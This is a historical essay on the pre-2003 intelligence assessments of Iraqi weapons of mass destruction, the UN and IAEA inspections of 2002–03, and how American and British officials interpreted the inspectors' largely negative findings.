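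Analysts also accepted parts of accounts that they knew contained nonsense. An Iraqi chemist claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts dismissed this as absurd but still believed his claim that Iraq had learned to keep VX stable. Another source described a castor oil factory that could be used to make sarin, a nerve agent. Castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so analysts supposed that the factory could make both. A true report can contain honest mistakes, but analysts who keep only the parts that fit their existing view will find support for it in almost any source.

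### Lorries and missing chemicals

From March 2002 analysts saw lorries moving material in and out of ammunition depots and other suspect sites. Some were Samarra-type tankers, which had accompanied chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the 1991 war, so the analysts concluded that the lorries were carrying chemical weapons. Because they saw many shipments at about eleven sites, they inferred that the army already had these weapons in its supply system, and that Iraq must therefore have resumed production within the past year.

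Each inference depended on the one before. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the previous one was, the conclusion would have had about an even chance of being right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The first inference may have been less likely than that, since the tankers could also have been there to supply water or put out fires.

Analysts may also have seen more traffic because they had more photographs. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, including an expansion in March 2002, the month analysts began to notice the shipments. It had not regularly photographed al-Musayyib, one of the most important sites, before then. Analysts therefore had no earlier level of traffic there for comparison, and not all of them knew this.

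The estimated size of the chemical stock came largely from the material balance. In 1999 the agencies had put it at 10 to 100 tonnes, based on discrepancies in Iraq's accounts, and calculated that Iraq could make another 200 tonnes from unaccounted-for ingredients. In October 2002 they wrote that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes and possibly as much as 500. The lower figure rested on the 1999 calculations. Analysts based the upper figure on how much agent Iraq had held before the 1991 war and how much it could deliver. They had inferred a stock of finished weapons, which nobody had seen, largely from ingredients missing from Iraq's accounts.

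The agencies knew how little evidence they had. In September 2002 the DIA wrote that there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or storing chemical weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out. In a November supplement to the estimate, the agencies admitted that they had almost no information on the size, composition or location of the stockpile. In January 2003 they nevertheless repeated the figure of 100 to 500 tonnes.

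The October estimate also cites gaps in Iraq's accounts as a sign that Iraq had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, with ranges of 650 to 900 kilometres. UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of the 819 that Iraq had imported. Unless that count was badly wrong, Iraq would have had to build most of the few dozen itself.

President Bush said publicly that inspectors had concluded Iraq had probably made two to four times the biological agent it admitted to, and he called this "a massive stockpile" that nobody had accounted for. But UNSCOM had calculated only that Iraq had the capacity to make about three times the 8,500 litres of anthrax it declared.

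### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were meant to be rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the rotor's wall. If so, they would be the first solid evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

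The case that the tubes were meant for centrifuges looked substantial. The alloy was strong enough, and the CIA thought the dimensions resembled those of two old centrifuge designs. Iraq had asked for tight tolerances and paid up to $17.50 a tube, which seemed excessive for ordinary rockets. In a first test, a contractor spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute. According to one report, whose wording CIA officers disputed, Saddam Hussein was closely following the purchase. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, also judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

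The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading nuclear experts, still thought the tubes were for rockets. Iraq already had an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, and had told the IAEA in 1996 that it made the rocket from this alloy. The tubes it was now ordering had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. The department had published the measurements in August 2001, but the army centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known them.

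The department also thought that the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled to make good rotors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that enrichment with tubes of this diameter was possible but inefficient. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before the 1991 war could do four or five times as much enrichment work. With the new tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The price was also ordinary, since an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 a tube for tubes without the tight tolerances.

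All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this to senior officials. But the order's value as evidence also depended on how likely it was if Iraq was only building rockets. Iraq had used identical tubes in its rockets, so the order was quite likely even without a nuclear programme. A country building centrifuges would probably have looked for a better tube. Given what the agencies could have known in 2002, the order was better evidence of rockets than of centrifuges. The tight tolerances were the best evidence for centrifuges, but the Energy Department replied that they were odd for centrifuges too, and that inexperienced engineers often ask for more precision than they need when copying a design.

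In early September 2002 the CIA rejected an officer's suggestion to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, on the grounds that the aluminum tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA and army analysts called this a cover story. IAEA inspectors were able to examine the rocket explanation after they returned to Iraq in November.

### Uranium from Niger

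The uranium claim began with three reports that a foreign intelligence service sent to the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. According to these reports, Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had planned to visit Niger in 1999, and the two countries had signed an agreement for 500 tonnes of uranium in July 2000. One report included a supposedly verbatim text of the agreement. Separate reporting from 1999 showed that the ambassador's visit was being arranged, which made the other claims more believable but did not show that he was going to buy uranium.

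When Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to investigate in February 2002. Niger's former prime minister told him that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state and would have known if there had been one. But he also said that an Iraqi delegation had met him in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He had let the matter drop because of the sanctions on Iraq. His account was some evidence that Iraq had been interested in buying uranium, and stronger evidence that no sale had taken place.

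Iraq already had more than 500 tonnes of uranium stored at Tuwaitha, but the IAEA checked it every year, so a secret programme would have had some reason to look for uranium elsewhere. In the October estimate, analysts claimed that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium, but only in the body of the text, where they added that they could not confirm whether Iraq had succeeded. Britain had published its own version of the claim on 24 September, saying that Iraq had sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa".

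On 9 October, just after the agencies had finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of papers that included the supposed agreement. The State Department's analysts soon doubted that the papers were genuine. The CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies for several months and kept giving officials the original story without mentioning the doubts. President Bush repeated the British claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, before the IAEA examined the papers and found that they were forged.

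### The October 2002 estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate sets out the joint view of the American intelligence agencies and records where they disagree. The agencies wrote the one on Iraq in about three weeks in September 2002, partly because members of Congress had asked for it, and delivered it ten days before Congress voted to authorise force. The main conclusion of the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (CIA, 2002), was that Iraq still had such programs.

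The change from the agencies' earlier judgments was large:

| Subject | Earlier judgment | October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | No major steps towards restarting it (December 2000) | Restarted around December 1998, according to most agencies |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could have them (late 1990s) | Iraq has them, and most parts of the programme are larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war |
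| Chemical production | No evidence of large-scale production (2001) | Iraq is again making mustard gas, sarin, cyclosarin and VX |
| Chemical stock | 10 to 100 tonnes (early 2002) | Probably at least 100 tonnes, possibly 500 |

The nuclear judgment is especially odd because most agencies now believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear program at about the time the inspectors left, although two years after that date they had seen no major steps. Later evidence about 1999 could have justified the change, but the order for the tubes came to light in 2001. Even if the tubes were for centrifuges, they could not show what Iraq was doing in 1999.

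The estimate ends with a list of confidence levels, which the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and that it was continuing, and in some areas expanding, all its banned programmes, including the nuclear one. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

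The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed about the nuclear programme. It thought that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep or acquire the means to build them. It did not claim that Iraq had no nuclear programme, but it did not think the evidence made "a compelling case" for a full one, and it refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. It accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and pointed out that Iraq had made little effort to keep the purchases secret. It called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious".

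The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, efforts to reassemble nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and the reports about African uranium. One of its analysts later told the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme, though the analyst denied any political pressure. The department's agreement is therefore weaker support for the conclusion than a count of agencies would suggest.

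The public saw a more confident version of the estimate. The CIA published this unclassified version in October 2002, and the White House released excerpts from the original only on 18 July 2003 (National Security Archive, *What the President Leaked*, 2006). The public version dropped "We assess that" from the original's "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents, and attributed the disagreement over the tubes to some "specialists" when whole agencies had dissented. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted forty caveats in the released excerpts that officials usually left out of other publications and statements.

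Near the start of the estimate, the agencies judged with high confidence that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because of its "vigorous denial and deception" (hiding activity and planting false signs). They then admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. After the surprises of 1991 and 1995, the likelihood of concealment was a good reason to give little weight to the absence of weapons in satellite images, but it was not evidence that the weapons existed. The agencies would also have lacked specific information if Iraq had nothing left to hide.

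Some analysts went further and treated failed searches as support for their view. In a memorandum about the mobile laboratories for a senior official, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The CIA overlooked that a failed search can make well-hidden laboratories more likely while making it less likely that there are any laboratories at all. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that Iraq has badly hidden laboratories, a 40 per cent chance that it has well-hidden ones and a 20 per cent chance that it has none. Inspectors are certain to find the badly hidden ones and certain to miss the others. If they find nothing, the chance of well-hidden laboratories rises from 40 to 67 per cent (40 out of 60), but the chance that there are any laboratories falls from 80 to 67 per cent.

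## November 2002 to March 2003: what the inspectors searched and found

UN inspectors resumed work in Iraq on 27 November 2002, nearly four years after the last teams had left. They had less than four months to check on the ground what American analysts had inferred from photographs, purchase orders and defectors' stories.

### How the inspectors searched

According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), its teams inspected sites without notice, Iraqis let them in promptly in virtually every case, and the inspectors saw no convincing evidence that anyone had known they were coming. They went to factories, ammunition depots, universities, farms, private houses and presidential sites, on holidays as well as weekdays. Iraq had often refused to let UNSCOM into sites, but Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* (June 2003) that Iraq never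 refused UNMOVIC.

At every site inspectors had known before 1998, a team recorded each building's purpose and contents. The team checked that the equipment UNSCOM had tagged was still there, took samples and asked the staff about their work since then. A restarted programme would probably have needed new machines or new uses for old ones, so the inspectors could look for signs of one by comparing each site with the records from 1998.

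In 1991 two inspectors had to climb a water tower to see lorries leaving by a back gate. UNMOVIC had eight helicopters, which could watch all the traffic around a large site while a team searched it. Iraq at first insisted on sending its own helicopters alongside them into the no-fly zones. UNMOVIC thought this unsafe and offered to carry the Iraqi escorts, known as minders, in its own aircraft. Iraq also refused to guarantee the safety of the American U-2 surveillance plane until 10 February. The U-2 first flew for UNMOVIC on 17 February and a French Mirage on 26 February, so UNMOVIC had its own aerial photographs only for the last month of inspections. The cameras it planned to install for continuous monitoring were still in Cyprus at the end of February.

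The teams carried ground-penetrating radar to look for buried rooms and equipment, ultrasonic detectors to examine the inside of warheads, and portable instruments for identifying chemicals. By mid-February UNMOVIC had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples and screened three-quarters of them in its Baghdad laboratory. The results were consistent with Iraq's declarations.

The IAEA could also look for radioactive traces some way from their source. In December 2002 its inspectors collected 91 samples from Iraq's main rivers and other watercourses. They detected radioactive substances that Iraq was allowed to use in medicine, which the IAEA took as confirmation that the survey was sensitive. This made the absence of traces from nuclear weapons work stronger evidence. Over 75 days the agency also drove a radiation detector about 8,000 kilometres around the country and made 125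 surveys, 42 of them at places its inspectors had never visited. UNMOVIC could not have detected a sealed shell of nerve agent from a distance in the same way.

The two bodies reported their progress to the Council as they went:

| Date in 2003 | UNMOVIC inspections (sites) | IAEA inspections (sites) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | About 300 (over 230) | 139 (106) |
| 14 February | Over 400 (over 300) | 177 (125) |
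| 28 February (UNMOVIC), 7 March (IAEA) | Over 550 (about 350) | 218 (141) |
| 17 March | 731 (411) | 237 (148) |

Inspectors had known of about four-fifths of the sites in each final total before 1998. UNMOVIC visited 88 new sites and the IAEA 27. According to the Arms Control Association, 22 per cent of UNMOVIC's inspections concerned chemical weapons, 28 per cent biological weapons and 30 per cent missiles. Mixed teams carried out the rest.

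Each visit counted as one inspection in these totals, however thoroughly the team searched the site. In early February one team searched 23 large bunkers and 81 outdoor storage areas at the Falluja Ammunition Depot, according to a summary by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2003). RFE/RL also reported that about a week later another team inspected only "selected" bunkers and warehouses at a depot at Al-Hadher that covered 100 square kilometres.

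### Interviews and documents

Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in private, but people could refuse. By 27 January UNMOVIC had asked 11 people, and all of them would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003). Three people who had refused changed their minds just before Blix and ElBaradei came to Baghdad in February. By 7 March UNMOVIC had asked 38 people and 10 had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. In the end, 14 of the 54 people asked accepted.

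The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose, at first with an Iraqi observer in the room and later without an observer but with a tape recorder running. Only two agreed to talk without either. By the time they left, neither the IAEA nor UNMOVIC had held any interviews abroad under the resolution with people from Iraq's weapons programmes, though the IAEA had settled the arrangements for doing so and had spoken to three Iraqi exiles.

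Scientists' denials that Iraq still had the weapons were weak evidence, even in private interviews, because a frightened scientist who knew where the weapons were would probably have denied it too. Interviews were more useful for details that inspectors could check against other records, and most of the IAEA's interviews helped in this way.

Iraq's declaration of 7 December ran to more than 12,000 pages. UNMOVIC found that the biological part was essentially a rearranged version of a 1997 declaration, and that the chemical and missile parts drew heavily on declarations from 1996. The new material dealt mainly with missiles and civilian biology since 1998 and contained little that could resolve the old questions about Iraq's weapons.

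Iraq became more forthcoming after Blix publicly criticised it on 27 January. On 12 February it gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who took part in the secret destruction of chemical weapons in 1991, and it later provided lists for biological weapons and missiles. It also appointed two commissions, one to search for banned items and the other for documents. On 7 March, Blix told the Council that a government which could still name the people who destroyed the weapons ought to have records of how much they destroyed (Blix 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). Inspectors never learned whether such records existed.

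The IAEA looked for documents that Iraq had not prepared for the inspectors. Customs investigators and computer specialists visited trading companies and the purchasing departments of state factories and copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data. The agency was still working through this material when the war began.

### What turned up

The inspectors' largest find was the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq had declared. It had flown further than the permitted 150 kilometres in Iraq's own tests, though Iraq argued that it was legal. On 10 and 11 February UNMOVIC consulted experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, Britain and the United States, who concluded unanimously that every version could exceed the limit. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and Iraq began doing so on 1 March.

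Iraq had destroyed 34 missiles by 7 March, when Blix told the Council, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks". The total reached 61 by 13 March, according to the IAEA (2003), and 72 by the time the inspectors left. There were still 25 missiles, about half the declared warheads and almost all the engines. Iraq had imported 380 engines for these missiles in breach of the arms embargo. The Arms Control Association reports that inspectors discovered 231 illegal engines, although Iraq had declared importing only 131.

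The missiles showed that Iraq had broken the rules on range and imports, but not that it was hiding chemical or biological weapons. Iraq itself had supplied the test data that proved the missile illegal.

On 16 January chemical experts found 12 empty rocket warheads, of a type made to carry chemical agent, in a depot at Al Ukhaidhir, south-west of Baghdad. Blix was concerned because the bunker was fairly new, so the warheads must have been moved there within the previous few years. Iraq then searched its other depots and reported four more at Al Taji, where UNMOVIC found another two. All 18 were empty, and UNMOVIC later concluded that they appeared to date from before 1990.

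Blix had asked the Council whether these warheads were the tip of an iceberg or pieces of ice that had broken up long ago. In June he said he had become a little more inclined to think they were debris. Iraq still had not accounted for several thousand chemical rockets. The box of empty warheads could have been forgotten through careless storekeeping, or it could have come from a larger stock that Iraq had moved elsewhere.

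Some of the digging supported Iraq's account. Iraq said that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs built to carry biological agents, and in February it began excavating the site at Al Aziziyah. The remains accounted for 104 bombs, which brought the total to 128 with the 24 that UNSCOM had recovered there earlier. Two of the newly excavated bombs still contained liquid that tested positive for anthrax. The remains showed that Iraq had told the truth about destroying many of its biological bombs, but they could not show how many it had made.

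The other finds were small. Inspectors found a laboratory quantity of an ingredient for mustard gas, a part from a cluster munition designed for chemical or biological agents, and modified fuel tanks, possibly for spraying such agents. They also confirmed Iraq's report that it had reinstalled eight pieces of banned chemical equipment. UNMOVIC had not finished studying Iraq's drones when the war began on 19 March, and Iraq was still sending extensive information about them that day.

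### Sites named by intelligence services

By the end of February, about a dozen countries had given UNMOVIC potentially useful information. Inspectors could use these tips to find sites missing from UNSCOM's files, and the governments could have their evidence checked.

Blix later said that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence services named. In remarks that the IAEA published, he listed the finds as a store of nuclear documents, some "Vulcan boosters" and several empty chemical warheads. The boosters are probably the missile motors that, according to Dawn's *Bush didn't read UN report, says Blix*, he said Iraq had imported illegally. None of the finds was a usable chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

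Blix did not say how many such sites the inspectors had visited. Penketh (2003), in *Blix*, quotes him as saying "a great many". Three finds would have been a respectable result from ten visits, but would suggest that most of the tips were worthless if there had been a hundred. Blix was "disappointed" with the intelligence he had received from the United States and Britain.

A box of papers caused the most excitement. Inspectors found it on 16 January, when a tip led them to a scientist's home, and many of the papers were about using lasers to enrich uranium. Blix told the Council on 27 January that the box held 3,000 pages and that he could not help thinking Iraq was deliberately hiding documents in private houses. Iraq replied that researchers sometimes took work home.

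By 14 February the IAEA had read the documents, which it counted as 2,000 pages. They included technical reports, minutes of meetings, personal notes and student theses, and appeared to be the scientist's own files. The agency already knew of all the activities and sites they described, and it found no sign that Iraq had resumed laser enrichment after 1991. UNMOVIC never found another such collection. One set of old papers in a scientist's house fits the Iraqi explanation at least as well as Blix's suspicion.

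In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) explained that visits that found nothing banned were still useful. At some of the named sites, inspectors found conventional munitions, which showed that Iraq was moving ordinary arms around the country. Blix also questioned one of the examples that Colin Powell had given the Council on 5 February, in which American analysts identified lorries at an ammunition depot as chemical decontamination vehicles and took them as a sign of chemical weapons. Iraq had declared the depot, so it would have expected inspectors there, and the two satellite photographs were taken several weeks apart. Blix thought that the movement of munitions in the time between the photographs could just as easily have been routine.

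An empty site might also mean that Iraqis had removed something before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors had seen no convincing sign that Iraq was warned of their visits in advance, but a government that moved its stocks often enough would not have needed a warning.

Blix told the Council in March that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. The IAEA also asked for such information. It received more towards the end, but described it as limited.

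### Mobile laboratories and underground sites

The mobile laboratories that Curveball described would have needed somewhere to stop. Blix said in June 2003 that his inspectors had been looking for sites where such units could be connected to support services. The inspectors also asked Iraq to show them every mobile system it had.

By 7 March UNMOVIC had made several inspections related to mobile weapons production. The teams had seen mobile laboratories for testing food, mobile workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment, but had found no evidence of banned activity. Blix did not claim to have ruled out mobile weapons laboratories. The inspectors had no system for stopping and checking vehicles on the roads, and he told the Council that they would need more staff for one.

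A biological team inspected Djerf al-Nadaf, a site in south-east Baghdad that Curveball had described, on 28 February. The daily statement published by the IAEA (2003) identifies it as a state seed company and gives no findings. Blix did not name the site in his speech a week later, when he reported no evidence of mobile weapons laboratories anywhere. The seed-processing containers he mentioned may have been there, but biological teams had also inspected seed plants near An Nu'maniyah on 10 February and at Al Fuwayjah on 17 February, according to the IAEA and the *UNMOVIC IAEA Press Statement on Inspection Activities in Iraq*.

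This tested Curveball's story better than the CIA's earlier checks had, because inspectors could look inside the buildings for signs that anyone had used them as he described.

Intelligence agencies had also suggested that Iraq was making or storing weapons underground. Inspectors checked buildings for hidden basements and used ground-penetrating radar at several locations. RFE/RL reported that one team surveyed land inside a school's perimeter and dug up a small part of it. The inspectors found no underground facilities for chemical or biological weapons. But the radar could help only where inspectors had a reason to use it, and Blix said in June that nobody could look into every cave in a big country.

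### The aluminium tubes and the magnets

The IAEA could test the nuclear claims more directly because Iraq's purchases had left contracts, samples and machinery to examine. To assess the aluminium tubes, it brought in a team of international experts on making centrifuges.

The agency reached its conclusion in stages. On 27 January ElBaradei said the tubes appeared consistent with rockets and would not suit centrifuges without modification. On 14 February he confirmed that Iraq had been making such rockets, but said his inspectors were still asking why it had wanted such tight tolerances, which were the best evidence for the centrifuge theory. Iraq handed over design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples.

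The tolerances had changed because the rocket project was muddled. Before 1987 Iraqi engineers set the original tolerances by measuring a small number of imported rockets, and their copies did not work well. The project stalled for long periods, and several committees tried to revive it, each changing the specifications. By 7 March the IAEA could explain both the purchase of the tubes and the changes in tolerances. It concluded that the tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the considerable redesign needed to use them that way.

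Most of the paperwork came from Iraq, which had lied to inspectors before, but the IAEA did not rely on Iraq's word alone. Its inspectors had seen that the rockets were real, it compared the documents with interviews and samples, and its own experts could judge how poorly the tubes suited a centrifuge. The Energy Department had reached much the same view of the tubes in Washington, without access to the factories.

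Inspectors also examined whether Iraq could make centrifuge parts itself. It still had a large quantity of strong aluminium bought in the 1980s, but its machines for shaping it into tubes were poor, and the IAEA thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could consistently achieve the precision a centrifuge needs. While investigating the tubes, inspectors found documents about buying carbon fibre, which Iraq had once used for centrifuge rotors. The fibre's specifications did not appear to match those of a rotor, and inspectors saw it being used for other things.

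The question of the magnets remained partly unresolved. Iraq had declared magnets of twelve designs, and the IAEA traced earlier purchases to their use in missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. Its experts found that none of the declared magnets could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. But in June 2001 Iraq had signed a contract for a production line to make its own. The line had not arrived, the IAEA thought the plan made economic sense, and Iraqis said the contract would not go ahead. Still, the agency believed Iraq probably had the expertise to make magnets for centrifuges, so it intended to keep monitoring the issue.

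### The Niger documents

Several governments gave the IAEA copies of documents that supposedly recorded the sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The agency questioned Iraq and Niger, which both denied any sale. It then compared the form, layout, contents and signatures of the documents with those of genuine letters from various offices of Niger's government. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Council that the agency had concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were "in fact not authentic".

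He also said there was no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. The agency's final report in April was more careful. Proving that the papers were forged showed that one set of allegations was unfounded, the agency wrote, but did not automatically mean that Iraq had never sought uranium. Iraq had acknowledged that one of its officials visited Niger and other African countries in February 1999, and suggested that this trip might have led to the allegations.

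The American and British governments' claims about the tubes and the uranium were among their most specific, which made them easier to check. The inspectors had no document to examine for the claim that Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent somewhere.

### What Blix and ElBaradei told the Council

On 14 February Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, "only a small number of empty chemical munitions". He also said that many banned items were unaccounted for, which he called a matter "of great significance". His example was about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, corresponding to the bombs missing from Iraq's wartime figures. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", he said, but added that the possibility was not excluded.

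ElBaradei was much firmer on 7 March. He said that after three months of intrusive inspections the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

ElBaradei could be firmer than Blix partly because he reported only on whether Iraq had restarted a programme, while Blix also had to report on stocks from before 1991. Blix's results on restarted programmes were similar, and he said in June that UNMOVIC had never found evidence that Iraq was continuing or resuming them. But he had told the Council in March that his office had little information about the years after 1998.

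ElBaradei also had much less old material to account for. In December his inspectors had counted, weighed and measured the uranium under IAEA seal at Tuwaitha and found no discrepancies. Blix's inspectors could not do the same with anthrax, because Iraq said it had poured its stock into the ground. Anthrax was the issue on which UNMOVIC came closest to saying that Iraq still had banned material, but Blix reviewed the evidence with his scientists and did not make that claim because he found the evidence "not compelling".

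ElBaradei based the word "plausible" on the IAEA's evidence that Iraq would have struggled to revive the programme, as well as on a search that had found nothing. Skilled people had left the country, and industry had decayed at most of the sites inspectors visited. Fewer than a third of the pre-1991 centrifuge staff remained at the successor to their old company. Inspectors had also visited the buildings that satellite photographs showed as new or rebuilt since 1998, and found no nuclear activity in them.

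The IAEA and UNMOVIC differed partly in how they described gaps in the evidence. The IAEA had kept 228 tonnes of HMX, a high explosive that can be used in a nuclear weapon, under seal in Iraq. Iraq said that since 1998 it had moved 32 tonnes of this, mostly to cement plants, as a booster for quarrying explosives. Inspectors checked the records and found traces of HMX at the storage sites Iraq had declared, but the amount used could not be measured after detonation. The IAEA reported that it had no way to verify the amounts and no indication of any other use. UNMOVIC would probably have listed the explosive as unaccounted for, which could have alarmed readers more even though the facts were the same.

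They also differed in how much they needed Iraq's cooperation. ElBaradei told the Council in February that intrusive inspections could establish whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation, though cooperation would make the work faster. Blix could not say the same about chemical and biological weapons, because he depended on Iraq for evidence. In early March he said that Iraq's recent efforts were welcome but could not be called "immediate" cooperation.

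### The time they asked for

On 27 January ElBaradei told the Council that, with sustained and active Iraqi cooperation, the IAEA should be able to give credible assurance "within the next few months" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme. He called those months "a valuable investment in peace". In its final report the agency estimated that it had needed another two to three months when it left on 17 March. Its unfinished work included investigating whether Iraq had done any work on the weapon itself, as opposed to the material for one.

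Blix estimated on 7 March that, even if Iraq cooperated actively, resolving the key remaining disarmament tasks "would not take years, nor weeks, but months". Monitoring would then continue so that inspectors could raise the alarm if Iraq resumed its weapons programmes.

In June 2003 Blix said that many items might have remained unaccounted for even with further cooperation, and that the Council might then have divided over whether to wait any longer. He thought interviews were the most promising line of inquiry. Iraq had given UNMOVIC lists of people who had handled or destroyed banned materials, but the inspectors left before they could interview the people listed who had helped destroy the anthrax. On 20 March, the day after the war began, the IAEA sent the Council its programme for the remaining work.

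## How the American and British governments answered the findings

By 17 March 2003, when the UN ordered its inspectors out of Iraq, American and British officials had given several reasons for not being reassured by the inspectors' reports. Some concerned things Iraq could have changed, such as its refusal to let surveillance planes fly. Others would have applied whatever the inspectors found, including one that Vice President Dick Cheney gave three months before the first inspector arrived.

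### "False comfort"

Cheney told a convention of war veterans in Nashville on 26 August 2002 that a return of inspectors would provide "no assurance whatsoever" that Iraq was complying with UN resolutions, and might give "false comfort" that Saddam Hussein was "back in his box". The White House published the transcript as *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention* (2002).

Cheney argued that inspectors in the 1990s had missed a great deal, even while running the most intrusive system of arms control in history. He said that in 1995 they were about to declare Iraq's chemical and long-range missile programmes accounted for when Hussein Kamel defected and documents were found on a farm. He concluded that the United States had often learned more from defectors than from inspections.

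There is a serious argument that inspections can leave a deceptive state safer than it would be without them. If its deception works, it gets the same clean report as a state with nothing to hide, and other governments relax.

This argument holds only if inspectors had almost no chance of detecting banned weapons. In the early 1990s they were unlikely to recognise a biological weapons plant, but they exposed the uranium programme within weeks, and Cheney said that they had found and destroyed thousands of chemical weapons. He was also judging inspections in general, before anyone knew what powers the new inspectors would have, so no later result could have changed his conclusion.

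Cheney said the United States knew that Iraq had resumed its pursuit of nuclear weapons, partly from the first-hand testimony of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. But Kamel left Iraq in 1995 and died in 1996, so he could not have known what Iraq did after the inspectors left in 1998. He had also told the inspectors that all the weapons were gone.

### Finding nothing as a sign of hiding

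On 15 January 2003, after about seven weeks of searching had produced little, Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, told reporters that the lack of new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's noncooperation" (RFE/RL, 2003). He said Iraq had designed its programmes to carry on during inspections and was skilled at denial and deception. He also suggested that the Iraqis might learn of American tips before the inspectors reached the site.

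Rumsfeld was talking about cooperation, and he took it as known that Iraq had weapons programmes. If it did, his reasoning works, because a cooperative Iraq would have led the inspectors to the programmes. Their failure to find any would then show that Iraq was not cooperating. But it proved nothing to anyone who doubted that the programmes existed, since inspectors would also have found nothing in a cooperative Iraq without weapons.

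British officials had prepared a similar explanation before the search began. On 11 October 2002, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), in which agency heads and senior officials agree the government's intelligence assessments, reported that Saddam Hussein was confident he could keep inspectors from finding any evidence before spring. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, later reconstructed this history from the government's files. Its *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* (2016) quotes the assessment at length.

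The JIC wrote that inspectors "might find evidence" if they had a tougher mandate and specific intelligence on where to look. Resolution 1441 supplied the tougher mandate four weeks later, and Britain later gave the inspectors information on 19 sites. Because the JIC had said only "might", finding nothing did not refute its forecast. But once both conditions had largely been met, the lack of finds should have counted for more than it would have in October.

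On 30 January, John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, wrote that it was odd that the regime did not seem worried about leaks, when thousands of people must have known about the concealment. He put this down to its "brutal discipline". He was also struck that Iraq could disperse its materials and documents around the country and receive surprise visits at hundreds of sites "without unforced errors or major slip ups". Both observations were also consistent with Iraq having nothing to conceal.

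Analysts also interpreted reports from inside Iraq as signs of concealment. In late November 2002 they learned that Saddam Hussein was confident that inspectors would find nothing. According to the Iraq Inquiry, they took this to mean that he trusted his hiding places. On 17 March 2003 they learned that he had neither asked about chemical weapons nor ordered anyone to reassemble them, and they again inferred concealment.

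Even empty sites could count against Iraq. On 12 February the office of Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Downing Street that few British tips had led to anything. It added that where there were no banned weapons "something else has often been concealed", and that the inspections had "revealed the Iraqi game". MI6 wanted to keep going until a tip led to "a find or a solid refusal of entry". It did not mention that, judging by the inspections so far, the Iraqis would most likely let the inspectors in and there would be nothing significant to find.

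### The IAEA's record

Cheney rejected the nuclear inspectors' findings on 16 March 2003, three days before the invasion. When an interviewer on the American television programme Meet the Press (2003) told him that the IAEA said Iraq had no nuclear programme, he replied that he and the CIA disagreed, and that "Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong".

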